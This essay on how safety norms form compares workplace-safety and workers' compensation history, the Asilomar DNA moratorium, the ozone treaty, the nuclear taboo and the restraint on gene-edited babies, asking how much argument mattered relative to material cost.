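Experiments on persuasion mostly measure people's opinions, but a safety norm has to change what organisations do, at their own expense. American manufacturers began to put guards on their machines in the 1910s, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and chemical companies agreed to give up a widely used product in the late 1980s. These cases differ in who argued for the precaution, who paid for it, how much harm had already occurred and what made the norm last, so comparing them helps to show how much argument contributed.

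### When accidents were cheap

In 1900, about 300 of every 100,000 American miners died at work, compared with about nine a century later. Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that American coal mines were much more dangerous than British ones, and that factories left most machines unguarded. He thinks this was partly because accidents cost employers so little.

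To win compensation, an injured worker had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Even then he could lose if he had known of the danger when he took the job, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he was partly to blame himself. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything. The judges' reasoning appears in an 1842 case, in which an engineer named Farwell sued a Massachusetts railway after another employee's mistake derailed his train. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* explains that the court ruled against Farwell partly because it thought workers were better placed than employers to prevent accidents.

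Reformers therefore had plenty of harm to point to, but for decades they achieved little. Massachusetts ordered factories to guard their belts and gears in 1877 (Chelius, *The Control of Industrial Accidents*), but most factory inspectorates had too few staff and too little power to enforce such rules. The reformer Crystal Eastman's 1910 study of accidents in Pittsburgh attributed only about a third of deaths to the workers' own negligence. In its foreword, *Editor's Forward*, Kellogg and Eastman (1910) complained that immigrants who came to do heavy work were leaving countries with modern accident laws for a region of "law-made anarchy".

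Railways were an early exception. Brakemen had to step between moving cars to couple them, and in 1889 this killed 1.73 of every thousand trainmen. A small group of regulators, workers and managers campaigned for automatic couplers and better brakes. Railways began to install them after 1888, Congress made them compulsory in 1893, and by 1901 the death rate from coupling had fallen to 0.78 per thousand. But the new equipment also made railways more productive, which offset part of its cost.

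### Who wanted workers' compensation?

In 1908, Congress limited the defences that interstate railways could use against injured employees. Aldrich estimates that the cost to a railway of a worker's death then rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and more than forty states passed one over the next eleven years. These laws made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault.

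Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate that if a New Jersey man who earned the average wage of $14.83 a week died at work, his widow and two children could expect $6.67 a week for nearly six years under workers' compensation. Under the old rules, a dead worker's family could expect about half a year's earnings on average. In most states the new payments were worth at least two years' earnings.

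Suppose a machine guard costs $10 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a fatal accident by one percentage point. If a death costs the employer $200, the guard saves him $2 a year on average and isn't worth buying. If a death costs him $2,000, the guard saves $20. The net cost c in the inequality m + s·p ≥ c then falls from $8 to −$10, so the employer will buy the guard even without moral conviction (m) or any assurance about what his competitors will do.

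This fits the materialist account, but someone had to persuade legislators to pass the workers' compensation laws. The economist Price Fishback thinks reformers mattered less than people often assume, because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain. Workers wanted more reliable compensation, insurers expected to sell more policies, and employers wanted to avoid unpredictable lawsuits. Employers could also recover some of the cost by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor find that non-union workers in coal and lumber paid for part of their new benefits through lower wages, while union members mostly did not.

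Interest also helps to explain when states adopted workers' compensation. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* (Fishback and Kantor, 1996) points out that accidents became more common in the first decade of the twentieth century, while legislatures and courts weakened employers' legal defences. Employers who had been content with the old rules could no longer rely on them. Reformers probably had more influence on details such as how much injured workers received.

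Witt doubts that employers needed compensation laws to make their costs predictable, since they could already buy insurance against lawsuits. Insurers also expected compensation to be more expensive, and one announced a 50 per cent increase in its rates after New York passed its law. He also points out that legislators could have responded to the accidents in other ways, for example by making it easier for unions to demand safer conditions. In his view, they chose compensation because of a new belief that managers could and should control every detail of production, which the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor was spreading as "scientific management". If managers ran the work, it seemed reasonable for them to pay for its accidents, whereas the judge in Farwell's case had assumed that workers were in control.

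Witt gives ideas the role Weber gave them, as switchmen that direct a material interest along one track rather than another. But Taylor's ideas spread partly because large factories had already taken many decisions away from skilled workers. It is also easier to show that reformers and businessmen talked about efficiency than that they would have rejected compensation without Taylor's ideas.

### Did compensation save lives?

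Once accidents became expensive, large companies set up safety departments, guarded their machines and required workers to wear protective glasses. In 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share information. In the steel industry, deaths per million hours of work fell from 0.40 in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. Aldrich attributes much of such improvement to higher accident costs, although electrification and lower staff turnover also made factories safer.

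Economists have compared states that adopted the laws at different times to separate the effect of the laws from that of these other changes. Fishback and Kantor review the results.

| Study | Deaths examined | Change associated with compensation laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chelius | Machinery accidents in 26 states, 1900–1940 | Fell |
| Buffum | The same deaths, with more control variables | Fell by less, possibly by chance |
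| Fishback | Coal mining in 23 states, 1903–1930 | Rose by 28% |
| Buffum | Coal mining, in a slightly different sample | Rose by 19% |

The coal results are surprising because mine owners also had to pay more for each accident. Fishback and Kantor attribute the results to the way miners worked. Owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost time he could have spent loading coal. Under the old rules, a miner whose haste caused a roof fall was likely to get little or nothing for his injuries. The new laws compensated him anyway, so he had less to lose by taking the risk, an effect economists call moral hazard.

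Factory workers had less to lose than miners by being careless, but their employers could do more to prevent carelessness. A factory foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours, while a mine foreman needed a whole day to walk to sixty separate workplaces underground. A factory owner could also fit a guard to a blade, but no equally cheap device would hold up a mine roof. Mine owners often found it cheaper to pay compensation than to hire enough supervisors. Some of the increase in recorded deaths may have come from better reporting.

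Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade safety for higher earnings. This assumes that the miners judged the danger correctly. Workers also faced pressure to take risks, since many of them regarded fearlessness as manly.

Compensation may have increased injuries in factories too. Chelius found that, among 2,627 establishments in 1967, injury rates were higher where workers could expect the firm to reimburse a larger share of their accident costs. He measured disabling injuries, most of which aren't fatal, so this doesn't contradict his finding that deaths from machinery fell. A worker may risk a finger because he will be compensated, but he has little reason to risk his life. Chelius also found that state safety standards made no difference except in the largest tenth of establishments, which inspectors probably watched more closely.

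It is unclear whether guarding machines became a norm or was only a way to save money. Employers who would have guarded their machines whatever others did, because guards lowered their costs, were not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Small firms help separate the two explanations, because they paid essentially the same insurance premium however many accidents they had. According to Aldrich, the new laws had little effect on them. If large companies had established a norm that every respectable employer followed, small firms should have improved too. They may also have been unable to afford safety engineers, but their record suggests that setting an example and urging others to follow it achieved little where safety didn't save the employer money.

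### A moratorium before any accident

Molecular biologists adopted a safety norm before their work had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned experiments with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain he and his staff were safe.

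Nobody would have punished Berg for going ahead, and stopping meant giving up a promising experiment, so his decision is good evidence that an argument changed a scientist's conduct. Other scientists soon faced the same question. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and the bacteria reproduced with the new genes. Several scientists who heard about this work asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg for advice.

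In April 1974, Berg and a small group of leading researchers wrote an open letter, which the journal *Science* published that July. According to *Asilomar Conference*, they recommended a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write safety rules, and an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

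The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that research should resume under strict rules, and the NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and protective clothing at P4. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

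As researchers gained experience, they found little sign of the dangers they had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the 1970s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. This fits the argument account well, since scientists adopted the norm when they had reason to suspect a danger and loosened it when the evidence suggested otherwise. But by then biotechnology companies also stood to gain from looser rules, so commercial interest could explain the relaxation too.

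### Why biologists could afford to wait

Of these cases, Asilomar is the strongest evidence that argument can change a norm before any harm occurs, but it was also an easy case. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Biologists who postponed one could work on something else in the meantime, and they risked losing credit for a discovery only if their rivals didn't wait too. In the inequality, c was low and depended mostly on what other laboratories did.

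Few people had the skills to do the work, and many of them knew one another. It would also have been hard to benefit from cheating in secret, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and anyone who published the result of a forbidden experiment would have revealed that he had broken the moratorium. An employer who leaves a machine unguarded doesn't face this problem, because he can sell his products without revealing how he made them.

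The guidelines had more force than the letter because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withdraw its money from anyone who didn't comply. The threat of losing funding can't fully explain the moratorium, which began two years before the NIH issued the guidelines and also held in countries where it funded little research. But American researchers knew who funded them, and may have expected the NIH to take the letter seriously.

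The scientists also had personal reasons for caution. They and their staff would have been the first to fall ill. Michael Rogers, a journalist at Asilomar, describes in *Biohazard* (1977) how lawyers there alarmed participants by talking about the lawsuits that might follow an infection. Many scientists also feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if the field didn't regulate itself. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on the research in 1977, which the National Library of Medicine overlooks when it says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

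The argument still mattered, because nobody would have feared a lawsuit or a new law unless someone had first explained how an experiment might cause an epidemic. Before Pollack and others raised the danger, the same biologists had the same funder and worked just as closely together, but they had no moratorium. A plausible argument was enough because the community was small and its members gave up little by pausing.

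Commercial pressure was already growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes an early tension between safety concerns and hopes of profiting from genetic engineering. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, although most said they would follow them. In 1977, while several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material after learning of the breach, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier. The norm survived, but biologists in 1977 had more to gain by breaking it than Berg's readers had in 1974.

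### From a theory to a ban on spray cans

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland also warned of a harm nobody had seen. In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter appeared, they published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and don't burn. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous, because the gases would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine atoms. Each atom would then attack ozone, the gas that protects life on the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

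Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second reaction, so it can repeat the process many thousands of times. Thinner ozone would let more ultraviolet light through and cause more skin cancer.

Manufacturers attacked the theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. Many American consumers bought fewer aerosols without waiting for such evidence. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

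Like the biologists' moratorium, the aerosol ban shows that people will sometimes act on an argument about a harm that hasn't happened. It also affected an industry rather than a few laboratories. But companies could replace CFCs in spray cans with hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, or with pumps. They had no equally good substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the United States didn't restrict those uses.

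The argument then weakened. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent. Meanwhile, DuPont stopped looking for substitutes because it no longer expected governments to restrict the remaining uses, and sales for those uses kept growing.

### DuPont changes its position

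The evidence and the decisions of governments and DuPont came in this order:

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Predictions, but no clear measured loss | The Vienna Convention promises research, without any cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe loss of ozone each spring over Antarctica | |
| September 1986 | Scientists still disagree about the cause | DuPont supports international limits on CFCs |
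| September 1987 | The cause remains unproven | The Montreal Protocol commits members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| March 1988 | An international panel blames CFCs, and also finds losses over the northern hemisphere | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | | Members agree to end production by 2000 |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole contributed less directly to the treaty than people often say, because scientists hadn't yet established its cause when governments signed. He gives more credit to close cooperation between scientists and diplomats. Still, negotiators knew about the hole, though they couldn't use it as proof, and news of it made an abstract prediction about ozone loss easier to believe.

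In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson emphasises the official scientific assessments of the mid-1980s. Before then, each side could cite whichever study suited it. A joint report by many leading scientists made it harder for opponents to deny that growing use of CFCs would eventually damage the ozone layer. On this view, the argument worked partly because governments had agreed on who could judge the evidence.

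DuPont's decision in 1986 to support limits on CFCs looks more like calculation. It had found possible substitutes, but they would cost several times as much, and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were legal. The company also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave European competitors free to sell them. An international limit would bind those competitors too and create a market for substitutes. DuPont still needed years of testing and investment, so Parson rejects some critics' suspicion that it had already perfected its substitutes and wanted a ban so that it could sell them.

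Evidence seems to have played a larger part in 1988. On 4 March, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify a large cut in CFCs. The panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making them. The cost of making substitutes can hardly have changed in three weeks. But the Protocol had already committed governments to halving the market, CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the report made lawsuits more likely. The report probably persuaded the company that the danger was real, at a time when accepting this no longer cost it very much.

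Regulation also made substitutes cheaper by giving companies a reason to look for them. After 1987, panels that included industry engineers reviewed each use of CFCs. They often found that companies could replace the gases sooner than expected, and some electronics manufacturers discovered they could clean circuit boards with water or not clean them at all. Parson thinks these reviews helped members tighten the Protocol as quickly as they did. If he is right, the low cost of substitutes was partly a result of the agreement, so it can't fully explain why governments signed.

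### Why countries stayed in

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains the Protocol mainly by the incentives it created. He cites an American government estimate that, even if no other country joined, reducing CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin-cancer deaths. Cutting CFCs was therefore in the country's interest, but only if Molina and Rowland were right. The United States had the same skin-cancer risk in 1973, when nobody knew of any reason to spend money on protecting the ozone layer.

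Poorer countries had less reason to join. Their people used few CFCs and wanted affordable refrigerators, and factories might have moved there to escape the limits. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. A country with c = 5, m = 1 and s = 3 has a threshold of (5 − 1)/3, or 1.33, so it would stay out even if every other country joined. If trade restrictions would cost an outsider up to 3 more, depending on how many countries have joined, s rises to 6 and the threshold falls to 0.67. The country will now join once it expects two-thirds of the others to do so, and assurance can create that expectation.

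The Protocol also supplied some of this assurance by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't have to worry about making expensive cuts while most of the market carried on as before. Barrett thinks the threat of trade restrictions was credible because members would want to carry it out to stop production from moving to countries outside the agreement.

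Trade restrictions may not have been enough for the largest developing countries, which had big markets of their own. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for substitutes. The problem had been identified through argument, which also gave the first members a reason to act, but payments and the threat of lost trade helped bring in countries that had less to gain. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

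### Disasters and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. In *After Disaster* (1997), he adds that the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time, so that officials can't quietly manage the news. The ozone hole fits only partly, because it had developed over several years and had no identifiable victims. A clearer example is the mine explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, which killed more than 360 men in December 1907. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, the disaster led to the law that created the federal Bureau of Mines in 1910.

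Focusing events don't always draw attention to the largest risk. Fishback's figures in *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* show that large accidents killed 899 men in 1907, but smaller ones killed 1,465. In 1908, large accidents killed only 319 people, while the death rate from smaller ones rose by about a tenth. Aldrich reports that the Bureau's research later helped reduce explosions, but underground coal mining as a whole became only modestly safer. Roof falls killed men one or two at a time, so they rarely made national news.

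In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described how such events lead to new laws. He argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently of one another. Experts may work on a proposal for years while no politician is interested. When a disaster or an election makes politicians look for an answer, a policy window opens, and campaigners can present their existing proposal as a solution to the new problem. Attention soon moves on, so campaigners who start writing a proposal only after the disaster are unlikely to succeed.

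New York had such a window in 1911. On 24 March the state's highest court struck down its 1910 workers' compensation law. The next day, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 workers, many of them young women who found an exit locked. Reformers and unions had been complaining about fire risks in clothing factories for years. The state set up a commission to investigate and passed dozens of laws over the next three years on matters such as exits, sprinklers and working hours. But most states adopted workers' compensation without such a disaster, and the biologists adopted their moratorium without any accident, so a focusing event isn't necessary for a new safety norm.

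A disaster can support both the materialist account and the account based on argument. Suppose a precaution costs a company $100,000 a year and would prevent an accident that would cost it $50 million. If managers put the yearly chance of the accident at one in a thousand, they expect the precaution to save $50,000 a year, so they refuse to pay for it. After a similar accident elsewhere, they may revise the chance to one in 250. The expected saving rises to $200,000 a year, so they pay. The danger hasn't changed, but the managers now believe what safety engineers had been telling them, which an advocate of the argument account can count as persuasion.

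The same accident might instead lead legislators to increase the company's liability to $200 million. Even if managers still think the chance is one in a thousand, the expected saving is again $200,000, and they make the same decision. A materialist would say that c has fallen. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether companies changed their practices before the law did, or whether companies in places with no new law changed theirs too. The same difficulty arises with incidents in AI development, since they can change both what developers believe and what they expect governments to do.

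Organised argument can also affect whether a disaster leads to discussion of prevention. Birkland found that earthquakes in the United States tended to produce more of this discussion than hurricanes, because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and after a storm Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. Both kinds of disaster destroyed a great deal of property, so the damage alone can't explain the difference.

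## Do norms of restraint hold when breaking them pays?

Companies could give up CFCs in spray cans because the alternatives were cheap, and the biologists who halted some of their experiments in 1974 lost only a few months. These cases don't show whether a safety norm survives when people have a lot to gain by breaking it. Two norms against using a dangerous technology may be better tests. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and almost all scientists have refrained from creating babies from gene-edited embryos.

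### Restraint that costs little

A person endorses a norm if she thinks people ought to follow it. A norm is robust if people keep following it when they would gain by breaking it. In the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, the left side is the most a person will give up to follow the norm, and she breaks it when c is greater.

Suppose one president would use nuclear weapons for any advantage worth more than 2, and another only for an advantage worth more than 8. If a nuclear strike would bring an advantage worth 1, both hold back, and a historian can't tell them apart. If it would bring an advantage worth 5, only the second holds back. Eighty years of restraint are therefore weak evidence of a robust norm unless some leader had a lot to gain from a nuclear strike.

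### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Tannenwald (1999) pointed out in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence, the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, can't explain restraint toward countries that had none, because it relies on leaders fearing a nuclear attack in return. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although it dropped conventional bombs with the force of dozens of Hiroshimas. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Countries without nuclear weapons also attacked countries that had them, as Argentina attacked Britain in 1982, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear reply.

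Tannenwald argues that a taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, helps explain this record of non-use. She claims only that there might have been more nuclear attacks without the taboo, not that it explains most of the restraint.

American leaders did not want a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In the 1950s many of them expected these to become ordinary weapons, and in 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the whole world would come to accept using them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, gives much of the credit for the taboo to the antinuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which pressed for a ban while the United States resisted. The campaigners appealed to an older principle that armies should not kill civilians. They also had to persuade people that every nuclear weapon was unacceptable,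 including small ones that a commander might fire at troops in a desert. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

### Was there anything to gain?

A materialist would reply that nuclear weapons were seldom useful in these wars. In 1966 four American physicists, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied whether small nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered troops under forest cover, and that American ports and bases would make much better targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons in return. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff work out what it would take to stop Iraqi divisions with nuclear weapons. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single division would have taken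 a considerable number, and that this confirmed his doubts about using them.

Leaders may also have feared setting a precedent. The country with the strongest conventional forces has the most to lose if others start to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary, so it can have a selfish reason to forgo even a strike that would work.

Material and moral explanations for restraint are hard to separate. Tannenwald notes that some apparently material reasons for restraint may depend on the nuclear taboo. A president who fears losing allies after a nuclear strike is protecting his country's interests, but the allies would leave because they think the strike was wrong. The physicists kept to military arguments in their report, but they wrote it out of alarm. Dyson later recalled that they began it after they heard a senior military man suggest throwing in a nuclear bomb now and then to keep the enemy guessing,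 and couldn't tell whether he was joking.

Korea is a better test than Vietnam, because the United States was taking heavy losses there when its nuclear advantage was overwhelming. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war. That makes it harder to believe that a strong taboo already existed. Tannenwald's evidence makes it likely that moral objections helped discourage nuclear use, but it can't show how large a military advantage they could have outweighed.

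### How many Americans would approve?

Surveys let researchers vary the military advantage of breaking a norm, which historians can't do with past wars. Older polls had suggested growing aversion to nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who approved of the atomic bombing of Japan fell from 85 per cent in a Gallup poll of August 1945 to 56 per cent in a Pew poll of 2015. But such polls did not make people choose between killing foreign civilians and losing many of their own soldiers (Stanford News, 2017).

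In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. Different groups read different estimates of how likely the conventional strike was to work.

| Chance that the conventional strike works | Chance that the nuclear strike works | Preferred the nuclear strike |
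|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 90% | 39% |
| 45% | 90% | 51% |

This comes close to measuring how much advantage it takes for people to abandon the norm. About four in five people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when they offered no advantage, but only about half did when using them doubled the chance of success. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which discusses an early version of the paper, points out that a real taboo should not shift this easily with advantages and disadvantages. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) reports that most of those who still chose conventional weapons were worried about setting a dangerous precedent rather than morally opposed. This evidence favours the materialist explanation, at least for the public.

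*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented survey respondents with a news story modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between a march on Tehran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 60 per cent of respondents approved of the bombing. Almost 60 per cent still approved when the researchers raised the number of civilian deaths to two million, as Sagan told an audience at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Fewer people said they preferred the bombing to the invasion, about 56 per cent in the first version and 48 per cent in the second. Apparently, some who would rather have avoided the bombing would still support a president who ordered it.

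Americans aren't unusual in this. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino published similar experiments from the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and in each country many people accepted a nuclear strike that would work better than a conventional one. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found Russians more reluctant to support nuclear use in a war with NATO. Another team, which has run variations of the Iran story since 2019, concludes in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) that people have no general attitude to nuclear weapons and that their answers depend heavily on the situation and on who they are.

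### Respondents are not presidents

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments use fictitious stories without real political stakes. A respondent reads that exactly 20,000 soldiers will die in an invasion, whereas a president would hear conflicting estimates. The certainty of the figures probably makes nuclear weapons look more attractive than they would in a real war. The respondent also won't have to order the strike or explain it to anyone.

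The experiments also measure private preferences, whereas a norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people expect of one another. A president may privately favour a strike but hold back because he expects allies, officers and other governments to condemn it. Foreign opinion could matter a good deal. Schwartz (2024) quotes an older assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while more people elsewhere, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just.

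Leaders may also be more cautious than the public. Lawyers, Guns & Money notes that by 2011 hardly anyone in either American party spoke seriously of a preventive nuclear attack on Iran, although some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials and officers in American wargames from 1958 to 1972 were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

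This reply weakens the surveys as evidence against the taboo, but they still matter. If most voters would approve of a nuclear strike, an elected leader has one less reason to refuse. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* draws this conclusion about President Trump, whom some people had hoped public opinion would restrain. If the public wouldn't punish a leader for breaking the norm, it would depend on the judgement of a small group.

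A more recent test came in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were losing ground in Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Russia made nuclear threats but did not carry them out. It had reason to heed China, which it depended on and whose leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons. It also had reason to fear retaliation, because the United States warned of catastrophic consequences. It's also unclear how much a nuclear strike would have helped the Russian army.

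### The call for restraint on gene editing

The norm against editing human embryos is much younger, and the incentive to break it is now growing. The gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can change it. Doctors already use gene editing to treat diseases such as sickle cell, but those treatments change only the patient's body. A person born from an edited embryo may pass on the changes, including any mistakes, to children and grandchildren.

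In March 2015 a group of scientists and lawyers strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to make babies. The group included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a moratorium before Asilomar. An international summit met in Washington that December. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* explains that the summit's organising committee supported laboratory research but opposed making babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. In 2017 the American national academies suggested that the practice might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, and did not call for a moratorium. The norm was therefore conditional from the beginning, and people who agreed that it was too early to do this could still disagree about when it would become acceptable.

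In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him at once. They objected that the method was too new and that the change was an enhancement rather than a treatment (Mullin 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

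The reaction shows that most scientists endorsed the norm, but not that they had enforced it. Several American scientists had known something of He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. The norm also failed to deter He Jiankui, who apparently hoped that being first would make him famous. The need to publish probably discouraged cheating in Berg's time, but He Jiankui revealed his work on purpose because he misjudged how other scientists would react.

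He Jiankui's punishment gave others a reason not to follow him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called this premature. Clinics also had little to sell, because CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA and human embryos usually repair such breaks badly. When the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli tried it on embryos, it deleted large sections of chromosomes and sometimes whole chromosomes (AZoLifeSciences, *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development*, 2026). A clinic had little reason to risk prison for a method likely to damage its patients' children.

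### Start-ups and moratoriums since 2025

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company that would try to create gene-edited babies, the first to say so publicly, according to NPR (2025). The gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington then raised about $30 million for another company, Preventive, which the Center for Genetics and Society lists as the largest known investment in the field. Its backers include the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (KQED). A third company, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned trials in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the center's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

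The possible rewards are large. Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for patients often cost millions (Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*). Some parents also badly want embryo editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who inherited a condition that causes bowel cancer and had most of her large intestine removed at 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one embryo without the mutation, but she miscarried. They have since invested in Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, and given it three embryos for research.

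The tools have improved too. In June 2026 Egli's team reported that it had edited embryos with base editing, which changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), a biologist who had thought the idea "a non-starter" six years earlier said the work made it possible again. But base editing still caused some unintended damage. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the bioengineer Krishanu Saha said the work was not a breakthrough and did not show that the method was ready for patients.

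Scientific bodies have responded by restating the norm. In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes enforcing it by strengthening laws, denying grants and academic credit to scientists who break it, and limiting their access to equipment. That November the organisations repeated the call and asked journals and regulators to deny such work any legitimacy (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In the inequality, these measures would raise s and lower c. But the call has no legal force (BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), and a company with private investors doesn't need grants or publications as much as a university scientist does.

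The organisations have their own interest in the norm. They represent companies that sell gene therapies for patients, and they say a premature attempt on embryos could damage trust in the whole field. The heads of two such companies took part in the meeting that led to the call, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The norm's most active defenders therefore lose little by following it, though that doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

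### What should happen next?

On the materialist account, restraint should weaken as editing becomes safer, cheaper and more profitable. It should fail first where the law is loose, and moral opinion should change afterwards. The timing so far fits this fairly well. The embryologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone moving toward clinical use until several companies appeared in 2025. The argument that parents should be able to spare their children a disease was much older than those companies. But the money and the tools had changed, and so, some observers told NPR, had the chance that the Trump administration would relax the rules.

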